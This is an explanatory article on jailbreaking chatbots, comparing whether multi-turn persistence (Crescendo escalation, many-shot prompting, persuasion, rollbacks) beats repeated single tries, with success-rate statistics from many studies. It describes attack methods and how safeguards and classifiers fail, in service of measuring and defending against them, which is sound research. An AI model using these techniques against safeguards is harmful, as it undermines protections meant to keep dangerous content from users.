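# Jailbreaking chatbots: what persistence gains an attacker and what ending the conversation changes

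## What a jailbreak is and how a chatbot conversation works

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a chatbot to produce content its maker trained it to refuse. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help building weapons or writing malware, and people have looked for ways around those refusals since the first of these products were released. An attempt can be a single message or a whole conversation in which the attacker rephrases the request, coaxes the chatbot and asks again after each refusal. Some makers now cut such conversations short, either with a fixed limit on their length or, in the case of Anthropic's Claude, by letting the model end a chat.

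### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and plain requests

In a mid-2026 post about the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This definition excludes ordinary requests. Chatbots answer many alarming-sounding questions because their makers decided to allow them. For example, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to discuss historical software vulnerabilities and to help defenders take malware apart, so a user who gets either kind of help hasn't jailbroken the model.

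A plain request that a model refuses nine times and answers the tenth is harder to classify. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can bring different replies. The user has not tricked the model, but it has produced what its maker trained it to refuse, and most tests would score the tenth reply as a success for the attacker. It is disputed how much of what persistence achieves comes from this random variation.

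In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is usually the target and may never find out, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. People in the field often use the two terms interchangeably, as the bug-bounty programme 0din does in its scoring scheme, *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The difference matters when deciding whether to close conversations, because closing one hinders a jailbreaker but mostly inconveniences the victim of a prompt injection.

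### What happens in a conversation

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. To the user, a series of turns feels like talking to something that remembers the exchange. In fact the model keeps no memory between replies, and the software around it creates the impression of one:

1. The user types a message. The software adds it to the end of a list that holds every earlier message and reply, usually with the operator's standing instructions at the top.
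2. The software sends the entire list to the model.
3. The model processes the list from the beginning and generates a reply, a fragment of a word at a time.
4. The software adds the reply to the list. When the user writes again, the whole list, now longer, goes back to the model.

The conversation history is the list of earlier turns. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, represents the process as rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁). At turn t, the model M produces the reply rₜ from the new message qₜ and the history Hₜ₋₁ of all earlier turns. The new message and reply then become part of the history for the next turn.

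The model's past replies help determine its next one, because a refusal or concession on the third turn is still in the text the model receives on the tenth. In very long conversations, though, the software may drop or summarise the oldest turns when the list outgrows what the model can take in. Zhang and colleagues describe how attackers exploit this history in a multi-turn attack. The attacker's early messages set up a harmless context and introduce assumptions, which the model accepts in its replies. The attacker makes the real aim explicit only once the accumulated text has made a refusal less likely. A new chat normally starts without the earlier concessions or refusals, although some apps have a memory feature that copies notes from old chats into new ones.

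In a consumer app, the company keeps the conversation history on its own servers. The user can continue the conversation and, in many apps, edit an earlier message, which removes everything after that point from what the model reads next. Researchers call this a rollback. A developer who calls the model through an application programming interface (API) usually stores the history in their own program and sends it with each request, though some companies offer to store it. A developer who stores the history can delete a refusal from it or insert a reply the model never gave.

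A company with a policy of ending conversations can apply it in an app by closing the record it holds. Over an API, there is often no conversation to close, because the company receives separate requests, each carrying whatever history the sender chose to include. The company can still block a request or cut off the customer, but those are different measures from ending a conversation.

### What can stop an answer

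The attacker's first obstacle is trained refusal. The maker uses examples and feedback to train the model to decline certain requests. The model bases each response on the whole conversation history, so everything the attacker has added to that history affects whether it declines.

Separate models called safety classifiers also screen what goes in or comes out and can block it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, and aims to block the two most dangerous. It also deliberately blocks a good deal of harmless material by letting through only requests that look clearly safe, and it set this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A block is therefore weak evidence about the user, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that encountering one does not by itself indicate a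 violation.

Account enforcement acts on the user. Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn people it suspects of violations, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Other companies combine their defences in much the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, surveyed its members' methods and the known limits of each in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025).

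For persistence, the important difference between these layers is how much history each can use. Trained refusal depends only on the current conversation. A classifier may examine one message, one reply or the whole conversation, depending on its design. Account enforcement can cover everything a user has done for months. An attacker who opens a new chat starts afresh with the model and perhaps with the classifier, but not with the people who review accounts. Persuading the model to comply also doesn't get an attacker past a separate filter on its output. For this reason, *Toward a safer future* (2026), in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduces a safety index, treats refusals by the model and refusals by the API separately.

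### Who is attacking

MLCommons (2025), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses the term "adversarial actors" for people who bypass a model's guardrails, though these people have very little in common.

Curious users try a forbidden question out of mischief or interest, perhaps reword it once or twice, and have no stake in the result. Hobbyists enjoy the puzzle. They trade techniques and may spend whole evenings on one model, often with no use for the answer.

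Paid testers attack models for a fee or a prize so that the makers can fix them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, draws on 19 public contests and counts 8.5 million conversations in which people or programs tried to break a model. Testers, and software that imitates them, supply most of the published numbers on jailbreaking. They are an unusual sample because they have time, skill and usually permission. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, so a researcher who lacks it breaks the same rule as a criminal. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

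The determined criminal wants the content itself and will spend money, put in effort and take risks to get it. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $58 for the weakest model and an estimated $14,000 or more for the two strongest. Hardly anyone would be deterred by $58, while $14,000 would rule out the curious user and nearly every hobbyist but would be a business expense for a well-funded criminal group. Whether a measure works therefore depends on the attacker, and much of the argument over ending conversations arises because people have different attackers in mind.

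### Attack success rate, budgets and judges

Researchers usually report an attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues define it as the percentage of harmful goals for which the model gives a response that a judge accepts as meeting the goal. They use 159 goals from HarmBench, a standard collection. Other researchers report the percentage of attempts that succeed, and the two figures can differ widely.

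In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance p and none affected the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty attempts would then break the first model about half the time and the second about 95% of the time. In practice, some goals are much harder than others, which lowers the true figure, while an attacker who learns from failures raises it. A success rate means little without the attack budget, which is how many turns, retries and restarts the attacker had. When Zhang and colleagues gave five published multi-turn attacks the same budgets, some lost much of their apparent advantage over the others.

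The judge is the person or, more often, the model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. This can be hard to decide, because a chatbot may agree to a request and then supply something vague or wrong, or refuse at first and then give away half the content. Zhang and colleagues gave the same attack outputs to three judges, two of which answered yes or no while the third scored harmfulness on a five-point scale. The measured success rate changed substantially because the judges defined failure, partial progress and success differently. One remedy is to have the judge answer more specific questions. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on threats to national security and public safety, provides four to seven yes-or-no questions written for each prompt. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart, to catch models that score well by refusing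 everything.

### How much a success is worth

Even a careful judge assesses only whether the model gave the forbidden content, not whether that content makes anyone more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* likewise separates tests of whether safeguards hold from "uplift studies", which examine how much AI adds to what its users can do.

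In November 2026 the Forum proposed a way to grade individual jailbreaks. It rates them on the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

Anthropic had already published its own draft scale, which covers only cyber attacks. Mitchell (2026) reported it at the start of July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The draft turns headings like these into a score by rating a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort and skill it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The sum of the ratings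 gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may later raise the level but not lower it.

The first axis alone can decide the rating, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is automatically level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be level 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a plain success rate would count both as breaks.

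On a scale like this, persistence mainly affects ease of use. A jailbreak that takes an expert forty turns should rate below one that anyone can paste into a chat box, at least until someone automates the forty turns. If ending conversations has any effect, it would also be on ease of use. The answer would take more work to get but would be just as dangerous once someone had it.

### Two questions and four positions

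Does persisting over many turns give an attacker anything that separate attempts would not? Does ending the conversation stop attackers, slow them down or send them elsewhere?

One view of what persistence gains an attacker is that a long conversation itself helps, because the history the attacker builds up leads the model to give answers it would not give to an opening message. The opposing view is that persistence is mostly repeated trying, and that an attacker with the same number of attempts in new conversations would do about as well.

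Supporters of ending conversations argue that closing a chat deprives the attacker of the conversation history, so each further attempt takes more effort and many people give up. Critics argue that attackers simply move to a new chat, a new account, another company's model, or an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run it without the maker's safeguards.

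## The view that a long conversation gives attackers new power

The claim that a long conversation itself helps an attacker has a modest version and an ambitious one. Hardly anyone disputes the modest version, which is that a well-prepared conversation history works better than a bare request. The ambitious version is that a history works better than any single message the attacker could have written with the same effort. The difference affects how much ending a conversation helps, because an attacker who can fit everything into one message loses little by starting again. Much of the evidence cited for the ambitious version supports only the modest one.

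Researchers have proposed four ways a conversation's history could help an attacker. The attacker can spread a harmful aim over messages that each look harmless. The model may stay consistent with answers it has already given. It may pick up a pattern from examples in the text. Its safety training may also weaken as the conversation grows. A single long conversation could involve all four.

### Harmful intent spread over harmless messages

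Models learn to refuse mostly from examples of recognisably harmful requests. An attacker who builds up to a harmful aim gradually may never send such a request. Even the last message can be short and vague, and harmful only in combination with the earlier turns, because everything it refers to is already in the conversation.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft introduced the best-known attack of this type, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker starts with a general question about the topic and escalates in small steps, each referring to something the model has just written. They reported high success rates against the main chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's, and against two of Meta's Llama models. They also wrote a program that runs the whole attack.

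Later in 2024, Li, Han and colleagues had human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, hold multi-turn conversations with models protected by the strongest published defences. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, they reported attack success rates above 70% against defences whose developers had reported rates below 10%. They published 537 of the conversations, which run from 2 to 34 turns.

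The single-digit figures came from automated attacks that used one message. Li and colleagues therefore changed two things at once, replacing a program with a person and one message with many. A person who can read a refusal and try another approach would probably beat a 2024 attack program even with single messages. The study showed that the defences were far weaker than their reported numbers implied, but it didn't isolate how much of the difference came from using many messages.

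Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the cause inside the model. They compared a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version given "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Circuit breakers had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. An automated Crescendo attack, with up to ten turns and ten rollbacks per attempt, still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the model without circuit breakers.

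To find out why, the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the numbers that the model computes internally for each fragment of text:

1. They ran thousands of harmless and harmful exchanges through the model, each with one question and one answer, and recorded its internal activity over the answer.
2. They trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless using that activity alone. It was right more than 99% of the time on exchanges it had not seen.
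3. They took the forbidden answer from the end of each Crescendo attack and kept it fixed, word for word, while varying how many of the earlier turns the model read before it.
4. They counted how much of the answer the classifier labelled as harmful each time.

The more of the conversation the model read, the less likely the classifier was to label the same answer harmful. In four of the five cases, adding one earlier turn caused most of the drop. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt statement of the attacker's goal, the share labelled harmful rose sharply. They suggest that each message in a Crescendo attack keeps the model's internal representations in a region associated with harmless text, so neither its trained refusal nor the circuit breakers are triggered.

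This is good evidence that conversation history changes how a model processes an answer, though it covers only five conversations with two versions of one small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that they trained their classifier on short exchanges. The classifier may have responded to some other difference between short and long conversations, rather than to what the model treats as harmful.

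Another of their tests is evidence against the ambitious claim. The researchers put the whole history, including the model's earlier replies, into one user message. The classifier's results were almost identical and the attack generally still worked, so dividing the text into turns made almost no difference. They add that this is not a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation. That is true for someone starting from nothing, but an attacker who has succeeded once already has the model's side. They also cite Aqrawi and Abbasi (2024), who found that a Crescendo conversation can often be condensed into a shorter single message. On this evidence, a conversation of many turns may be a good way to find a text that works, even if the attacker can then use that text without the turns.

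### Consistency with earlier answers

Psychologists have found that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A language model that has just helped with something mild might likewise be more willing to help with something worse. It has no reputation to protect, but it learned to write from human text, in which people who have said yes usually keep saying yes.

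Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested this along with six other principles of persuasion. They held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. For each principle, they compared a persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. To test commitment, they got the model to do something milder before making the real request. Compliance rose from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the lidocaine instructions. Across all seven principles, average compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

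Luck cannot explain an effect that large, because two separate attempts with a 0.7% chance each would produce at least one success only about 1.4% of the time. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect of persuasion fell from 39 to 28 percentage points, but commitment remained the most reliable of the seven techniques.

However, the requests were mild, and the model's refusals were erratic even without persuasion. It answered the lidocaine question 0.7% of the time with one control prompt and 99.9% of the time with another. Because a neutral change of wording can shift compliance that much, the measured effect of persuasion depends heavily on which control prompt the researchers chose. A pilot with the larger GPT-4o found a weaker effect, partly because in many cases that model already refused or complied nearly every time.

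The researchers now describe that 2025 study as preliminary. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger one, with 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models had reasoning switched on, so they worked through the request before replying. The researchers asked them how to make six regulated substances. Across all the persuasion techniques, average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, a much smaller gain than in the 2025 study. The models' reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user was trying to flatter them. Commitment still had a large effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%.

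The commitment condition is close to a direct test of what conversation history adds. In the control, the user made only the target request, which succeeded 47% of the time. In the commitment condition, the user first asked about a related but easier substance, received an answer, and then made the target request. An attacker could instead use both messages for separate attempts at the target request. If each attempt has a 47% chance of success, two attempts would succeed at most 72% of the time. The earlier turn therefore gives the attacker at least 11 points more than a second try would, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the 36-point difference between the two conditions.

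Meincke and colleagues selected substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Persuasion can make the most difference on borderline requests like these. We can't tell from the results whether a small concession would sway a model that refuses practically every time, as makers intend for the most dangerous requests.

It is also unclear whether consistency is the cause, since the first answer also puts relevant chemistry into the history and establishes that such questions get answered in this conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer some evidence from another experiment, in which they prevented the model from using its own earlier replies when it processed the final answer. In some attacks the classifier then scored the final answer as more harmful, so the earlier replies had been helping the attacker. In others it made little difference, and the attack seemed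 to depend mostly on the user's messages. Presenting the model's replies as part of a user's message hardly mattered either, though it should have if the cause were consistency with the model's own statements in particular.

### Learning from examples in the text

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. For example, a model given several English sentences with French translations, followed by another English sentence, will usually translate the last one into French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is one of the main reasons the models are useful.

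*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) describes an attack that uses a long prompt to overcome safety training. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real question. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern and answers it. The attack became feasible when companies made the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) large enough to hold hundreds of examples.

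The effect follows a power law. In its simplest form:

NLL(n) ≈ C · n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, and NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how unlikely the model is to give the forbidden answer. C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. If α were 0.5, each fourfold increase in examples would halve the NLL. Each additional example therefore lowers the NLL by less than the one before, but Anil et al. found no point, up to hundreds of examples, at which adding more stopped helping. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the relationship on Llama 3.1 8B.

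Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the original study, reports that further safety training only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. In the formula, it raised C but left α unchanged, so a long enough prompt would still succeed. Changing the prompt before the model reads it worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a similar remedy that adds one fixed example of safe behaviour and requires no retraining. The paper describes the attack's mechanism as still unexplained, and suggests that the harmful examples affect the model much as a small amount of extra training would.

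Many-shot jailbreaking normally takes a single message, with every example written by the attacker in advance, though supporters of the view that long conversations help attackers often cite this research. Applying the result to a real conversation assumes that the answers an attacker actually obtains work like the invented ones. That seems plausible, since the model processes both as text. But a typical chat has far fewer than hundreds of turns, and if the attack is going badly, many of them contain refusals. Those turns would then work as examples of refusing, which is one reason attackers use rollbacks to remove them.

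### Safety training that weakens as a chat grows

The fourth explanation is that safeguards can weaken over a long conversation even if the attacker uses no technique. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that over a long one "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

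This is unusually direct evidence, because a company has little reason to disclose such a weakness. But OpenAI gave no failure rates, and it was discussing people in distress, whose conversations may last for weeks and who are not trying to get around safeguards. It also didn't explain the cause. Developers may do most of their safety training on short exchanges, so that a very long chat is unlike those in which the model learned to refuse.

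Research on many-shot attacks offers some support. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared attacks of different kinds and lengths on several models and found that context length mattered more than the characteristics of the attack. If that is right, some of the effect Anil et al. measured may come from the amount of text rather than from anything the model learns from the examples.

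OpenAI has since worked on the problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. The Decoder, a news site, reported OpenAI's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that, with a further update in May 2026, safe responses in long single chats improved by 50% in tests involving suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in tests involving harm to others. The company published these gains without the rates before and after, so readers cannot tell how much weakness remains. The gains do suggest that the weakness depends on training and that makers can reduce it.

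OpenAI achieved the May gains by training the model to use what came earlier in a conversation. A request that looks innocent on its own may look different after an hour of talk about hurting someone. So a long history also gives the model more evidence about the user, and an attacker who reveals too much early on may have more trouble getting later requests answered. In the same update, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one chat into another. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though the company says it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

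### Cisco's test of fifteen closed models

Most of the experiments above used small or old models. The broadest recent evidence comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the networking and security company Cisco. In May 2026, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from five developers. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and made about 466 multi-turn attacks on each, 6,986 in total. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies by reframing a refused request, adopting a persona, escalating gradually or splitting a task into parts.

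Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table gives both rates for nine of the models. The other six, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
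| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Cisco sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in finding models unsafe on their own. In its announcement of the results, it argues that protection has to move outside the model and mentions its own product, AI Defense. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the content filters and standing instructions that companies add to finished products. An attacker might have considerably less success against a finished product.

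In the table, attacks on GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded with one message but succeeded about a quarter of the time with several. This difference would isolate the effect of extra turns, and so strongly support the ambitious claim, only if both tests had pursued the same harmful goals. Conley and Chang never say that they did. They drew on separate sets of single-turn and multi-turn attacks and classified them in different ways. They also deliberately included prompts with a high success rate, and they describe their design as "comparative rather than causal". Cisco says in its announcement that it tested every model on the same prompt banks, which makes the models comparable with one another but doesn't make the two tests comparable.

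A multi-turn attack also gives the attacker more chances to succeed, because it allows more messages. At Claude Opus 4.5's single-turn rate, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 10.5% of the time, close to the 11.16% that Cisco measured over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 13%, about half the measured rate. The goals may have differed, so neither figure is conclusive, but they show how large a gap repeated tries alone could produce.

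The results for the Amazon models are evidence against the view that more turns always help an attacker. All three models resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single-turn ones, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models despite failing a third of the single-turn prompts. The single-turn set may have contained tricks to which these models are especially vulnerable, or the models may become more careful as a conversation develops. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

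Comparisons within each test are more reliable. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its single-turn rate by 30% and its multi-turn rate by 51%, on the same attacks. The models' ranking also changed considerably between the tests. Resistance to multi-turn attacks therefore seems to be partly separate from resistance to single-turn attacks, since a multi-turn test that was simply harder would have raised all the rates and left the ranking roughly unchanged. However, differences in subject matter could also change the ranking.

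The type of attack mattered less than the choice of model. Average success rates across all 15 models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation in the style of Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. Within each of the five attack types, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Crescendo may have had the lowest average because developers have had two years since its publication to train against it, but the report doesn't test this explanation.

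Cisco had earlier tested eight open-weight models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn ones, with a maximum success rate of 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. Cisco concludes from the two studies that the weakness is common to open and closed models. The multi-turn rates reasonably support that conclusion, but the ratios depend on how well the single-turn and multi-turn tests match.

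### One turn and several turns for the same goals

A fairer comparison would hold the goal fixed and change only the number of turns. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *MultiBreak*, which presents a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks on 2,665 harmful goals. Each attack is a script of two to six user messages, written in advance by a model trained for the purpose. A different attack generator wrote single-turn prompts for the same goals. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

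The comparison favored the scripts over the single-turn prompts, however. Song and colleagues built their collection by trying scripts on several models, keeping those that succeeded in at least three-quarters of the tests, and rewriting promising failures. They report no such selection for the single-turn prompts. Picking the categories with the lowest single-turn rates also inflates the apparent gain, because some of those rates will have been low by chance.

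A smaller test in their appendix avoids part of this problem. The researchers took 50 new goals from another collection and had their trained models write multi-turn scripts for them. The paper does not report selecting these scripts for success. On Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 8.0% with the original single prompts to 20.8% with two to six turns. On Qwen3 8B it rose from 8.0% to 14.8%, and on a small DeepSeek model from 14.0% to 16.8%. With seven to ten turns, the rate rose slightly further on Qwen and DeepSeek but fell to 14.8% on Llama. Even this comparison favours the scripts, because they were purpose-built attacks and nobody had optimised the single prompts for these models. The gains are still far smaller than the headline figures, and they do not grow steadily with length.

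Even these numbers are uncertain because the judges disagreed. For the full benchmark on the DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83.3% of the attacks as successful and the other 26.6%. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the stricter judge 13.4% of the time and with the more lenient one 77.2% of the time. However, the lenient judge also judged 60% of the answers that the reviewers considered harmless to be successful attacks.

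Other results in the study support the idea that conversations pose a problem of their own. Two defences designed for multi-turn attacks worked fairly well, and one reduced the success rate against GPT-4.1 mini from 71.0% to 19.4%. How a model refuses may also matter. Llama 3.1 tended to refuse in a few words and leave the attacker nothing to build on. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 usually kept the conversation going after a warning or refusal, which Song and colleagues suspect makes them easier to jailbreak over several turns.

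The researchers also allowed each script up to ten tries. According to the stricter judge, the share of scripts that succeeded at least once rose from 26.6% to 77.9% on the DeepSeek model, and from 63.0% to 95.7% on Llama 3.1. Each try used the same user messages, so the results differed only because of random variation in the model's replies.

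## The view that persistence is mostly repeated trying

Song and colleagues got a gain from repetition alone, and people who think persistence is mostly repeated trying suspect that ordinary multi-turn attacks gain in much the same way. A single-turn test gives the attacker one reply, while a ten-turn conversation gives up to ten, any of which might contain the forbidden content. If a model usually refuses but not always, an attacker who collects more replies will succeed more often, even if the earlier turns have no effect on the later ones.

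### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that can be jailbroken on 2% of tries looks fairly safe in a test that sends one message per goal. But the chance of at least one success rises to about 18% after ten tries, 50% after 35, and 87% after 100.

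Repetition on this scale could explain some results that researchers have attributed to conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025) introduces an automated multi-turn attack and reports a success rate of 86% over five turns, compared with 35% for one turn. The paper attributes the gain to the attack's use of the model's replies and to long exchanges that weaken the model's defences. Five independent tries at 35% would succeed about 88% of the time, slightly more often than the attack did.

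That calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. At the other extreme, 35% of the requests might always succeed and the rest always fail. Five separate tries would then still succeed on only 35%, and the conversation would account for the entire gain. The two published rates fit either explanation. To distinguish them, researchers would have to give the single-turn attacker five attempts as well.

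### Why real curves flatten

Real requests vary widely in difficulty. If 10 of 100 requests succeed on a fifth of tries and the other 90 never succeed, the average chance per try is still 2%, but 100 tries at each request will succeed on only 10 of them, instead of the 87 expected if all were equally difficult. Most collections of requests fall between these two cases. If all of Song and colleagues' scripts had been equally likely to work on the DeepSeek model, ten tries would have raised the success rate from 26.6% to about 95%, instead of the observed 77.9%.

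Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, gave the best-known description of the resulting curve. Their program sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, each time with small random changes to the surface of the text. It eventually broke 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered only 0.6% of them when asked once in plain words. A hundred tries were enough to break 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still argue about the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted to the results:

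−log(ASR) ≈ a · N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests for which every try has failed. If b were 0.3, ten times as many tries would halve the left side. Using the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

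Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why the curve has this shape. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially and therefore faster than a power law. The researchers checked the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that individual requests behave this way. The average success rate improves more slowly because a few requests have an extremely small p, and these make up most of what is left once the easier ones have succeeded. They proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. One small Llama model had no such group of very hard requests, and the success rate against it rose faster than a power law would predict.

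A request that has failed many times may still succeed with more tries, so the flattening can be mistaken for safety. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the results of the first 100 tries to predict success after 1,000. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula treats a request that failed all 100 times as impossible, and these predictions missed by 12.04 percentage points on average. Assuming instead that difficulty follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, cut the average error to 1.66 points.

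They also found that the attack that works better on the first try may not work better over many tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random surface changes started out behind ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, but overtook it by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, the surface changes had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Song and colleagues used ADV-LLM to write the single-turn prompts for their main comparison and gave each prompt one try, so we can infer little from their result about how single messages would compare if the attacker could send many.

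Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*) and other teams now test defences with hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the shape of the curve at very large budgets matters. Biroli (2026, *Escaping Alignment*) argues that it isn't a clean power law because the exponent grows slowly as tries accumulate. If so, a forecast with a fixed exponent would understate what a very persistent attacker achieves. His model extrapolated well from 100 tries to 10,000. However, he tested it on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numbers inside them, which an attacker can't do to a company's chatbot.

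### When another try is really another try

The simple formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts that repeat the same words are often far from independent. With 500 tries per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests when they randomly varied the text as when they left it unchanged, depending on the model.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a defence's average block rate can be. On Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, one defence stopped 99.8% of individual tries, but an attacker with 100 tries at each of 100 goals still reached 12 of them. A separate safety classifier stopped only 95.6% of tries, but the attacker reached only 10 goals. The simple formula, which assumes that all goals are equally hard, would have predicted about 18 and 99. The classifier let through far more tries,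 but they were concentrated on a few goals that the attacker had already reached.

The defence with the better average asked the model to judge a request and answer it in the same pass. This was a weakness because every retry produced a new safety decision along with a new answer. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text doesn't give an attacker that second chance. The same researchers also found that 100 supposed tries in an early version of their experiment were really one try repeated, because they had sent identical text to a model with its randomness switched off.

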